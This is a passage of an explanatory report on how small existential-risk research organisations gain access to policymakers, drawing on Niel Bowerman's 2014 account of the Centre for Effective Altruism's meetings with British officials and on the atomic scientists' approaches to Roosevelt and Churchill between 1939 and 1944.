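# How small research organisations gain access to policymakers on existential risk, and how far that access depends on the quality of their proposals

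## What does access to policymakers mean, and which groups seek it for existential risk?

Since the 1940s, small groups of scientists and researchers have asked governments to act against dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation. The first groups worked on nuclear weapons, while most groups today work on artificial intelligence or engineered pathogens. To succeed, they need access to policymakers, meaning anyone who makes public policy or directly advises those who do. Access can mean half an hour with a junior official or helping to draft a law, so counting the two together gives a confused picture of how well these groups do.

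### Existential risk and effective altruism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term in this sense in 2002, according to the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and his definition included disasters that some people would survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves the survivors at subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. The second example is not a collapse in the usual sense, but it would also be irreversible. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. An official deciding whether to pay for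 virus surveillance does not need to settle that dispute, because a disaster on this scale would kill many of today's voters.

The Centre for Effective Altruism describes effective altruism as a philosophy and a movement whose followers use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of helping others. William MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people involved in the Centre chose the name on 3 December 2011. If a catastrophe would destroy an enormous amount of value, even a tiny cut in its probability can have a very high expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance of securing it). Many effective altruists have accepted this argument and put money and careers into existential risk. However, concern about human survival is much older than the movement, and many people who work on the problem are not effective altruists.

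### What kind of group

The research groups that seek access to policymakers on existential risk have anything from a handful to a few dozen staff, and philanthropists fund them. They have no mass membership whose votes a politician might want, and they sell nothing whose price a new rule would change. If a minister turns them away, probably only the researchers themselves will complain, whereas a minister who turns away a manufacturers' association may soon hear from legislators with a factory in their constituency.

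*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, such as policy, governance and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. The average is about eleven each, but just over half have eight or fewer. The figures are rough because they rely on guesses about what share of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety. The list also includes AI companies and government bodies, which are very different from small think tanks; the largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count.

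The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that advises officials on extreme risks from AI and biology and on how governments manage risk in general. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile for donors from about 2023, put its staff at nine, with plans for fifteen by 2025. Much of its money comes from foundations. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a recommended grant of £4 million over three years, with an offer to match other donations up to a further £3 million.

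ControlAI is closer to a campaign group. According to its *About Us*, it drafts bills, makes videos, seeks press coverage and lobbies politicians. In Britain it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common non-profit form, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for social-welfare organisations that allows extensive lobbying. Its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), the German parliament's public record of lobbyists, lists donations as its main source of funds.

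Even without a commercial stake, an organisation that depends on grants has good reason to show its donors that powerful people listen to it. Much of the public evidence about access comes from annual reports and funders' profiles. Founders Pledge, for example, described CLTR's influence while recommending it to donors. Such evidence is still worth using, but it calls for some care about exactly what a group claims to have achieved.

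### Whom a group can approach

Within one department, a UK minister can commission work, change guidance or ask for a clause in a government bill. Expensive proposals also need the Treasury's approval, and those that affect another department need that department's agreement. Civil servants prepare the options from which ministers choose. They cannot commit the government to a contested policy, but they write the drafts, run the consultations and know which existing programme could absorb a new idea. Political advisers, known in Whitehall as special advisers, owe their jobs to a particular minister and normally leave when that minister does. They judge how the party and the press would react to a proposal, and they strongly influence what the minister sees.

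Members of the Commons and the Lords who are not ministers have less direct power. They can question ministers, propose amendments and sit on select committees, which take evidence and publish reports to which the government must reply. They can also introduce private members' bills, which rarely become law without government support. A group that meets one of these legislators may gain a useful ally but seldom gets a decision.

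In the United States, unlike in Britain, cabinet secretaries do not sit in the legislature, and officials in the federal agencies write detailed rules under laws that Congress has passed. Congress also controls spending. One bill authorises a programme and a separate appropriations bill supplies the money, so a group can win the first and still see the programme go unfunded. Legislators therefore matter more than most of their British counterparts, and so do their staffers, the employees who handle meetings, research and bills. A staffer in a member's personal office may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology at once. Committee staffers have narrower portfolios and usually do more of the detailed drafting.

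*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in and around the British government, Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have little time to think beyond the next task. Another, who worked to influence legislators, described helping a senior congressional staffer make a small change to the wording of a directive, after which a significant sum went to research on the ethics of one catastrophic risk. By this account, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. The story comes from someone who takes some of the credit, and Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so it cannot show how often such things happen. It does suggest that meeting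 a staffer can sometimes be more useful than meeting the member of Congress.

### The channels

A private meeting is the most flexible channel and the hardest to study. The group can speak plainly, and the official can admit ignorance or explain what is politically impossible. Often neither side publishes an account, so researchers have to judge the meeting's effect from the participants' memories, which may conflict.

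Anyone with something relevant to say may submit written evidence when a select committee announces an inquiry. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, did so in April 2026 for a House of Lords inquiry into how ready Britain is for major emergencies. According to *Dr Nikolai Kazantsev contributes to House of Lords inquiry on national resilience* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge college Clare Hall, its fellow's contribution dealt with national production capability. That subject is some way from human extinction. This is fairly typical of how these groups use open calls, since they submit whichever part of their work fits the subject the committee has set.

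Government departments run consultations in much the same way, usually while they are still preparing a policy. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) was CSER's response to the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on a national resilience strategy. American agencies publish most proposed rules for public comment before finalising them. Submitting a response takes work but no contacts, so a long list of submissions is weak evidence that anyone in government wanted to hear from the group.

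Oral testimony is stronger evidence of access, because a committee has to choose its witnesses. The transcript of one UK Parliament hearing on the government's Resilience Framework shows CLTR's head of risk management policy answering questions alongside the chair of the National Preparedness Commission, a fellow of an American think tank and an executive from a cybersecurity firm. Testifying puts a group's views on the public record and in front of several legislators at once, but each witness gets only a share of the session, and the committee picks the questions. US congressional committees also choose their witnesses, though the two parties usually do so separately.

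The remaining channels bring a group closer to the daily work of politics. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal cross-party group of British legislators with a common interest, often run with help from an outside organisation. It has no legislative power, but it provides a standing reason to invite legislators to events and keep talking to those who attend. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, for example, had a co-coordinator who was also a research affiliate at CSER. In a secondment, an organisation lends a member of staff to a government department for some months or years. The secondee sees drafts that outsiders never see and learns how the department reaches decisions, but works for the department and cannot simply promote the lending organisation's proposals.

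### Three degrees of access

A first meeting is a single conversation or hearing that a policymaker grants to an unfamiliar group. Continuing access begins when officials ask the group back, consult it on drafts or introduce it to colleagues. Uptake is official action on a proposal: a bill, a budget line, a new body or a changed rule.

An invented case shows how a group can gain access to policymakers without changing policy. Six researchers in Bristol worry that someone could order the pieces of a dangerous virus from companies that make DNA to specification. They write to a health minister and get a thirty-minute meeting. The minister agrees that the danger is real and asks what the government should do, and the researchers answer that it should take the problem much more seriously. A civil servant emails a week later, asks the group to comment on a paragraph of a risk document, and thanks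 it for its reply. Two years later, British suppliers still check orders as they did before, and no bill, budget or regulation addresses the problem. The group had a first meeting and, for a while, some continuing access, but no uptake, though it could truthfully tell its donors that it had been advising the government.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists over 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year, more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as a national security threat, and two debates in the House of Lords. The briefings are mostly evidence of first meetings. A legislator's public support is worth more than a meeting, and a debate can help lead to a law, but neither counts as uptake because neither is official action on a proposal.

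Founders Pledge makes a stronger claim for CLTR, crediting it with contributing to several policy changes. These include a Ministry of Defence strategy that mentions AI as a potential extreme risk, and the decision to extend the horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal survey of threats, from two years to five. The longer horizon would count as uptake because it changes a rule. The mention in the strategy is a borderline case, since it need not oblige anyone to act. CLTR's contribution is also hard to check from outside, because officials already inclined to make a change may well have consulted people who agreed with them.

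Groups also don't always gain these degrees of access in order. A civil servant can take an idea from a published paper whose authors never met anyone in government. A group can also be a trusted source of advice for years without government adopting any of its own proposals, though its advice may still have been useful.

### Three senses of a good proposal

People who call a proposal good may mean that its analysis is sound, in that the problem exists, the remedy would reduce it, and the side effects are tolerable. They may mean that it is precise. A precise proposal contains an ask, which is a specific action that a particular official could take, and specifies the money or legal power to be used. Or they may mean that it is politically feasible, so that someone with the authority to act could do so without spending more money or losing more goodwill than they are willing to.

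The Bristol researchers had a sound worry but no proposal. Suppose they return with a proposal for a law requiring every supplier to screen every order and every buyer to hold a licence. That is precise and may be sound, but universities would object to the licences, and the minister might not want that dispute. If the researchers then settled for a voluntary pledge from the three largest suppliers, the minister could announce it next week, but it would change nothing because all three already screen their orders.

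Precision matters partly because officials have to persuade other officials to back a proposal. A health-security specialist at the United Nations told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know exactly what that means and what return it will get. People who write budgets had no standard definition to work with. An AI policymaker in the same study found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms.

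A proposal's feasibility can depend on its wording as well as its cost. One interviewee thought that the term "global catastrophic risk", a broader category that includes disasters humanity would survive, "scares" senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" was closer to ideas they already used. Another hoped that within three to five years they could mention the subject to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Those interviews date from 2019 and 2020, and the vocabulary has probably become less alarming since. Events and changes in who holds office also affect a proposal's feasibility, mostly without changing the soundness of its analysis.

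This third sense risks making "good proposals succeed" true by definition, because anyone can call a proposal infeasible after officials turn it down. To avoid that, one has to judge feasibility by what people could have known beforehand: what the measure would cost, who would lose by it, whether it needed a new law, and whether anyone in office had a reason to champion it.

This report tests the claim that small groups can get meetings with policymakers fairly easily, but that good proposals are scarce. The claim goes back to Niel Bowerman's account of the Centre for Effective Altruism's early meetings in London.

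## What happened when the Centre for Effective Altruism took policy ideas to the British government?

Bowerman, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, published his account in September 2014. He had a doctorate in physics, had served on Barack Obama's energy and environment policy team in the 2008 campaign, and had advised the president of the Maldives on climate science. Six colleagues, including the philosophers Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, shared most of the work. In about a year they drew up hundreds of policy options and held more than a dozen meetings with politicians, party advisers and civil servants.

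Besides extinction, the team had ideas for reducing poverty and animal suffering, advancing science and improving how governments make decisions. Officials found many of the ideas promising or interesting, but set aside the overwhelming majority without looking further. Most of the ideas that did get a closer look had flaws, offered smaller benefits than the team had hoped, or had no politician who wanted to push for them in public.

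Bowerman does not say how many of the hundreds of options the team presented. Even if it presented only fifty, fifteen one-hour meetings would have left less than twenty minutes for each.

### Why officials turned the ideas down

Officials rejected proposals to fund research on forecasting and to increase funding for research on global catastrophic risks, because the government would have to pay. They rejected a tax on all meat that was not free-range, and an end to certain farm subsidies, because some voters would lose money. According to Bowerman, officials raised this second objection even when the savings to other voters would exceed the losses. This problem is common in politics, because farmers who lose a subsidy know whom to blame and taxpayers who each save a few pounds will probably never notice.

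Other ideas failed because they would have used up time and goodwill that a politician could put into something more promising. Shelters against a global catastrophe were "too weird", and more immigration was "too unpopular". Interest groups could have blocked a minimum crate size for pregnant pigs. The team concluded that ideas were most likely to progress if they required little or no time and goodwill from politicians.

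Most of these proposals were infeasible in ways the team could have foreseen. A tax on all meat that is not free-range is precise, and the case for it may be sound, but the team could have predicted without meeting officials that politicians would dislike it. The shelters are a harder case, because an idea can stop seeming weird even if the proposal stays the same. Bowerman is also reporting the reasons as he understood them, and an official who thinks an idea is bad may say there is no money to be polite.

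Bowerman had seen climate scientists make similar mistakes. In his example, they notice that carbon dioxide emissions from European road transport are rising and decide that Europe should cut them. They start promoting a policy, such as requiring a certain share of biofuel in petrol, without comparing it with other ways of cutting the same emissions. They also haven't asked who would oppose it or whether a small change would win some opponents over. He suggests that scientists hand their idea to policy analysts and accept that it will probably lose to something better. If an analyst likes the idea, the scientist can stay on as an adviser, as Drew Shindell did when the US State Department developed the Climate and Clean Air Coalition.

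### The two proposals that went furthest

The team dropped the ideas that were not clearly feasible, which left a much shorter list to investigate. Bowerman describes two of these proposals in detail. The team hoped both would bring expert knowledge about new technologies to decision-makers.

One idea was an intergovernmental panel on biotechnological risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC summarises the state of climate science every six or seven years but does no research of its own. It had greatly influenced the climate debate and won a Nobel Peace Prize, and the team wondered whether a similar body could have as much influence on the debate about biotechnological risk. Steve Stedman, a former assistant secretary-general at the United Nations, had already received money to set up such a panel. He spoke to more than fifty experts and found no senior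 figure willing to champion it and no general feeling that it would succeed. He returned the remaining money and moved on.

Bowerman mainly blames a lack of consensus. Biologists disagreed about whether anyone should do certain dangerous experiments at all, and whether creating new pathogens in the laboratory did more harm than good. Another obstacle was that IPCC authors work unpaid, which made the job unattractive to the senior people the panel would need. Biologists who raised the alarm would also be inviting restrictions on their own and their colleagues' laboratories, whereas climate scientists who did so had kept their freedom to do research and gained funding.

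The conflict of interest may have mattered more than the lack of consensus, because agreement on the facts would not remove it. A virologist can accept that an experiment is dangerous and still not want a panel whose reports might lead governments to ban it. A panel can also help experts reach a consensus as well as report one. Bowerman says that scientists set up the IPCC to show the world that they agreed, but two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. The basic physics was well settled by then, but the panel's first report, two years later, still left open how much of the observed warming was natural.

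The other proposal was for the science and technology committee of the Commons or the Lords to hold an inquiry into "unprecedented technological risk", with a focus on existential risk. The government would have to reply, which might give the committee some influence over policy, and the inquiry might prompt people to work out possible responses to these risks. But select committees mostly compile what witnesses tell them. Hardly anyone had studied what governments could do about existential risk, and there was no consensus, so Bowerman doubted that a committee would make strong recommendations. The team would also have needed several sympathetic committee members, including one willing to spend a lot of time leading the inquiry. He thought the idea might be worth another try once researchers had developed a prioritised set of proposals. A Lords committee took up a similar subject in 2021.

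Bowerman thought both proposals failed because each was a way of communicating the majority view among experts, and the field was too new to have one. Even within the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed, people disagreed on important points. Better drafting could not have fixed this, and the team had few workable proposals partly because the research to support them had not been done yet.

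### A model of the stages

To explain what had gone wrong, Bowerman adapted the economist Herbert Simon's "rational model", in which a policymaker identifies a problem, lists the options, works out their consequences and chooses between them. He added that, from the second stage to the fourth, someone has to build a coalition of the people who must agree, as well as someone doing the analysis. Stages can overlap, and a group can sometimes skip one. He also distinguished a response, a desired outcome such as lower emissions, from a policy, a way of achieving that outcome, such as a cap on emissions with tradable permits.

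| Stage | Analysis (A) | Coalition (B) | Existential risk from AI in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather evidence | None | Under way |
| 2 | Identify the problem | People who agree that it is a problem | Analysis under way, a little coalition-building |
| 3 | Identify responses | People who support a response | A little analysis, too early for a coalition |
| 4 | Develop policies | People who support a particular policy | Too early for both |
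| 5 | Implement the policy | None | Too early |

The last column gives Bowerman's tentative view of the work on AI. He thought a few pioneers might usefully work on the later stages, but most people would make more progress on the earlier ones. British climate policy was much further along, and most of the remaining work was in developing policies, building support for them and getting them implemented. This was one reason he had left climate science, where he had worked mostly on stage 1.

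On this model, the biotechnology panel was an attempt to build a coalition around responses (3B) when the coalition around the problem (2B) was still too small. The team had hoped a select committee would identify responses and policies and then advocate them, but committees do not do that kind of research. Bowerman thought committees were more useful near the end, when a policy already had supporters and needed help becoming law.

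The model also fits what happened in the meetings. Officials accepted more readily than Bowerman had expected that new technologies posed a serious risk. The conversation then turned to what the government should do, and the team had least to say about that. Officials expected the team to develop responses, so they did not start working on any themselves. This is probably the best evidence in his account that the team lacked proposals more than it lacked meetings. It is not conclusive, though, because officials can agree that a problem exists without committing to act on it.

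Bowerman himself lists several weaknesses in the model. A visible coalition can provoke an opposing one. A group that works patiently through the early stages can miss an easy win that needs only a few supporters, like the small wording change in a congressional directive that one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described. The model leaves out elections, wars and disasters, which can change what is possible overnight and are important in the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy windows. It also groups journalists, voters, interest groups and political elites into a single "coalition", although they have very different roles.

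### How much the meetings prove

"We found it easier than expected to gain access to policymakers," Bowerman wrote. He inferred that once the team had more feasible responses, and more support for them, it would be able to take them to policymakers. He was predicting future access, which does not mean that officials would adopt the proposals.

The sentence is hard to use as evidence about access in general. Bowerman does not say how many requests officials ignored or refused, or how many meetings the team had expected, and a team that expected very few would be delighted with a dozen. The team also brought ideas on many subjects, so an official who agreed to a meeting may have been more interested in poverty or scientific research than in human extinction.

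The team also had Oxford's backing. Several members held posts at the university, which had been bringing policymakers together on this subject for years. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008) describes a day-long event that the institute held with another Oxford programme for academics and policymakers to discuss how governments, particularly Britain's, could prepare for catastrophes. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. A new group without the support of a well-known university or a senior diplomat could not count on the same welcome.

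A later success would not have settled the matter either, because Bowerman expected to return with both better proposals and more supporters. If officials had then welcomed the team warmly, it would have been hard to tell whether they were responding to the proposals or to the support.

### The briefing and the chief scientist's report

The team did get some attention for the problem itself. Its briefing, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), circulated in several departments, and Bowerman says senior civil servants, advisers and politicians read it. The briefing had seven authors, all from Oxford or Cambridge, and covered synthetic biology, geoengineering, AI and "distributed manufacturing" (making goods, including weapons, without central factories).

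They tried to estimate the danger's cost in dollars. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. They assumed no growth and discounted future income at 3 per cent a year (treating money as worth less the later it arrives), which made all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion. They spread a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe evenly over a century, or 0.1 per cent a year, and assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of future output. The expected loss was $2,000 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001, or $200 billion a year.

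The 10 per cent figure is the weakest number in this calculation. It came from participants at an Oxford conference on global risks, who were probably more worried than most people. Even if the figure was right, $200 billion is the value of removing the entire danger for a year. A Treasury official would want to know how much of the danger a particular measure would remove and how much it would cost.

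The Future of Humanity Institute briefing suggested that governments include these risks in their horizon scanning (the routine search for future threats and opportunities) and commission an independent review like Nicholas Stern's on the economics of climate change. It also proposed a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, and compulsory insurance for institutes doing potentially dangerous research. These are sensible places to start, and the contact point is fairly concrete. But the briefing addressed its ideas for research to "a national government or intergovernmental agency" and attached no department or budget to any of its suggestions, so an official who agreed with them would still have had to work out what to do next.

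Officials also invited the team to contribute a chapter to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014. The invitation is better evidence of continuing access than a circulated briefing, because someone in government had to choose the authors. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) covered engineered pathogens and AI, and two Cambridge researchers supplied a case study on geoengineering. The volume carries a notice at the front that the contributions do not represent the policy of any government.

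The chapter shows that experts were far from agreeing about AI. Beckstead and Ord describe a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. The median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance that AI able to do most human jobs would be "extremely bad" for humanity, to the point of existential catastrophe. They contrast this with a 2009 meeting of about twenty leading AI researchers, where a panel was sceptical of such outcomes and wanted to reassure the public. Beckstead and Ord criticise both sources and conclude that nobody could rule out a real risk, so the subject deserved more investigation and a place in the government's horizon scanning. They admit that preparations for such risks are bound to be speculative, which makes it hard to agree on a response.

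### The Global Priorities Project

The Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, carried on the work. Early in 2015 its two nearly full-time staff, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt, took questions online in *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*. They said that they had more introductions to people in governments and foundations than they could follow up, and that decision-makers had begun to approach them privately for advice. They were raising money at the time, so they had a reason to stress demand. They also reported having hundreds of ideas, and several person-years of work waiting that consisted only of adapting existing research to a particular audience. By their account, they lacked the staff to turn research into something an official could use.

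Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt's work on the government's National Risk Assessment had taught them to start from problems officials were already struggling with and to produce something short and usable, preferably on paper and delivered to the office. One contact in central government thought that decision-makers still did not understand discount rates and would welcome a clear how-to note, though the subject was far removed from preventing human extinction. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt had scaled back outreach to British policymakers until after the general election that May. They thought that influencing policy would more realistically take five to fifteen years than one to three.

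### The report for Finland

In February 2016 the project brought twenty academics and policymakers from five countries to Oxford for two days. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they proposed more than 140 concrete objectives for the next five to ten years. The three they ranked highest were events on existential risk alongside conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. Any well-funded group could have organised the events or the prize without a government's help. The participants often gave lower ratings to measures that would reduce a risk directly, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. The organisers acknowledged that this might reflect who attended.

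The workshop fed into a project funded by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. In Helsinki, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism held a full-day workshop with several Finnish government agencies, followed by meetings at the Office of the President and with groups working on policy planning and arms control. This is much stronger evidence of continuing access than anything in Bowerman's account, because a government was paying for the advice and several government bodies had set aside time to hear it.

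The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) was the result. Its six authors started with 107 ideas from their own brainstorming, the Oxford workshop and a joint session with CSER in Cambridge. They threw out duplicates and ideas that were too vague to act on or had no relevance to the international community. Team members received the remaining ideas in random order and separately scored each one for difficulty, value and the resources already going into it. They then studied seventeen ideas, narrowed them to six with advice from specialists, and recommended three.

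They recommended that governments develop rules for research on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), run international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and build international attention to existential risk. Their shortlist of six proposals had also included a large increase in research funding, but they dropped it after feedback from a workshop. British officials had turned down much the same idea a few years earlier.

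The Global Priorities Project also excluded ideas so specific that only one actor could pursue them. That made sense in a report for the whole international community, but it ruled out requests to particular governments or organisations. The pandemic recommendation is the most concrete of the three. It describes the types of exercise, names bodies that should take part, such as the World Health Organization and Interpol, and suggests starting with a group of countries that already work closely together. The recommendation on attention is much less specific, with options ranging from a one-day course for diplomats to a new UN office. The Global Priorities Project admits that the international community could carry out all of these options with no tangible result.

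The university publicised the report in February 2017 under the headline *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017). Finland had paid for the report and helped to shape it, but neither the report nor the announcement records a Finnish commitment to any of the recommendations. Commissioning the report shows that a government valued the group's advice, but not that it adopted it.

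Cambridge also claims some of the credit. *Existential Risk*, the university's case study for a national research assessment that affects universities' public funding, lists "inspiring the Finnish government to commission the report" among CSER's achievements. It cites a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University in Finland. One testimonial, collected for an assessment that rewards influence, cannot show that Finland would have done nothing without Cambridge. The claim is compatible with Oxford's part, since one centre can suggest a project and another can carry it out. The staff also overlapped. Haydn Belfield worked on the British meetings, co-wrote the report for Finland and joined CSER in January 2017.

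## How did the atomic scientists get a hearing from 1939 to 1946?

Bowerman's team had Oxford's backing but few workable proposals. The physicists who took their worries about nuclear weapons to governments between 1939 and 1946 had much greater prestige and several Nobel prizes between them. They made four main approaches, with requests ranging from a few thousand dollars' worth of graphite to a lasting understanding with the Soviet Union.

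### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction later that year. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and so on, releasing a huge amount of energy. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found at Columbia University that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. This made a bomb a serious possibility, and German chemists had been the first to split uranium.

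In *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of interviews taped around 1960, Szilard describes two failed approaches to the US Navy. First Enrico Fermi, who had just won a Nobel prize, cautiously explained the possibilities to a navy committee. Nothing came of the meeting, but a navy adviser rang another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a fascist. In July Szilard asked the same adviser for money, and he replied that the navy could hardly support such research but would like to hear about any interesting results.

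Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner also feared that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove to Long Island to find him. He had never heard of a chain reaction, but he understood at once and agreed to write to a Belgian minister, with a copy to the State Department. Szilard was uneasy about this plan and consulted Gustav Stolper, a refugee economist. Stolper sent him to Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him to ignore the government departments and offered to take a letter from Einstein to the president in person.

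In a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939 (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005), Einstein warned of extremely powerful bombs and suggested that the president choose someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists. This person, who might have no official post, would look after the supply of uranium ore and help raise private money for experiments. Roosevelt could have done this without a new law or a budget.

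Szilard sent the letter on to Sachs in mid-August, and Sachs kept it for about eight weeks. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he feared Roosevelt might overlook or misunderstand it, so he waited until he could present it in person on 11 October. By then Germany had invaded Poland. Szilard and his friends didn't know Sachs's reasons and had just decided to give him two more weeks before trying someone else. Roosevelt replied to Einstein that he had set up a board under the head of the Bureau of Standards, with members from the army and navy (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

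The board met the physicists on 21 October. The physicists had planned to ask only for the government's blessing, which would help them raise money from foundations. But when another physicist's views on costs came up, the army's representative, a colonel, asked how much they needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, which slows neutrons down, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that might follow. The colonel then explained at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the army's budget, and the colonel told them they could have their $2,000.

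Szilard heard nothing more from Washington for over three months. By his account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. He got things moving again by threatening to publish a paper on how to produce a chain reaction. He sent it to a journal in February, and Einstein warned Sachs that it would be printed unless someone stopped it. The committee met again in April, and the $6,000 arrived that spring. In June the committee's chairman dissolved a new advisory group that included Szilard and Fermi, because Congress might object to spending large sums on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Columbia finally received a $40,000 contract in the autumn.

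The United States started a full industrial effort on 6 December 1941, nearly twenty-six months after Sachs saw Roosevelt. Szilard credited British scientists, who had pointed out that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, was practical. He thought American physicists had failed to tell their government this because secrecy rules kept him and Fermi from comparing notes with the people working on uranium-235. If he is right, better analysis did more to produce the bomb programme than the meeting with Roosevelt, which led to a committee. The approach of war and the arrival of more energetic administrators must have helped too.

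The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies risks from AI, commissioned a case study from Katja Grace on whether Szilard had foreseen the danger and reduced it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the results. Grace agrees that Szilard and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, who set up the committee in response, but she doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration.

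Szilard's group was also offering the army something governments at war usually want, a weapon that the enemy might otherwise get first. In the next two approaches, scientists asked governments to accept limits on how they used such a weapon.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in London how far the Allies had got with the bomb. Aaserud explains in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Otherwise, he thought, they would destroy the trust they needed to negotiate international control after the war. He ultimately hoped for an "open world". Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, later explained in *The New York Review of Books* that this meant a world in which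 nobody could keep secret anything that threatened other countries' security.

Bohr had more powerful helpers than any other scientist in this period. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the project, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, would not back him officially but advised him in private. With their agreement, Bohr spoke to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter reported that the president was impressed and wanted Bohr to tell Churchill of his interest.

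Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, helped to arrange a meeting between Bohr and Churchill. Dale feared that Bohr would fail because of his "philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper". They met on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. Churchill and Cherwell argued with each other, and Bohr barely managed to speak. Bohr wrote to Churchill six days later. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) opens with his impressions of the bomb project, and Oppenheimer knew of no reply to it.

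Roosevelt was much friendlier. Bohr prepared an eight-page memorandum, and Frankfurter passed it to the president, who received Bohr on 26 August and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. In the memorandum, Bohr wrote that countries could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what concessions each would make. He left the "actual political possibilities" to statesmen. In the passages Oppenheimer quotes, Bohr does not say who should speak to Stalin, when, or how much to reveal.

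Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September. The Atomic Archive prints their memorandum as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, after the project's British code name. In it they rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about the bomb, and said they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration". They agreed that Britain and the United States should continue to collaborate fully after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr, to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

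The agreement's typed date is 18 September 1944, but a note in the margin of the British copy corrects it to the 19th. Roosevelt and Churchill kept the agreement so secret that American officials had no authenticated text after Roosevelt died. The US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one, which came with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Oppenheimer points out that Bohr wanted to approach Stalin privately first, and to tell the world only if that went well. Three days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt discussed Bohr with Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) summarised Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and control of the bomb by Britain and the United States after the war. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Although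 Bohr had spoken to both leaders, even an official as well informed as Bush could not correctly describe his proposal after hearing about it from the others at the meeting.

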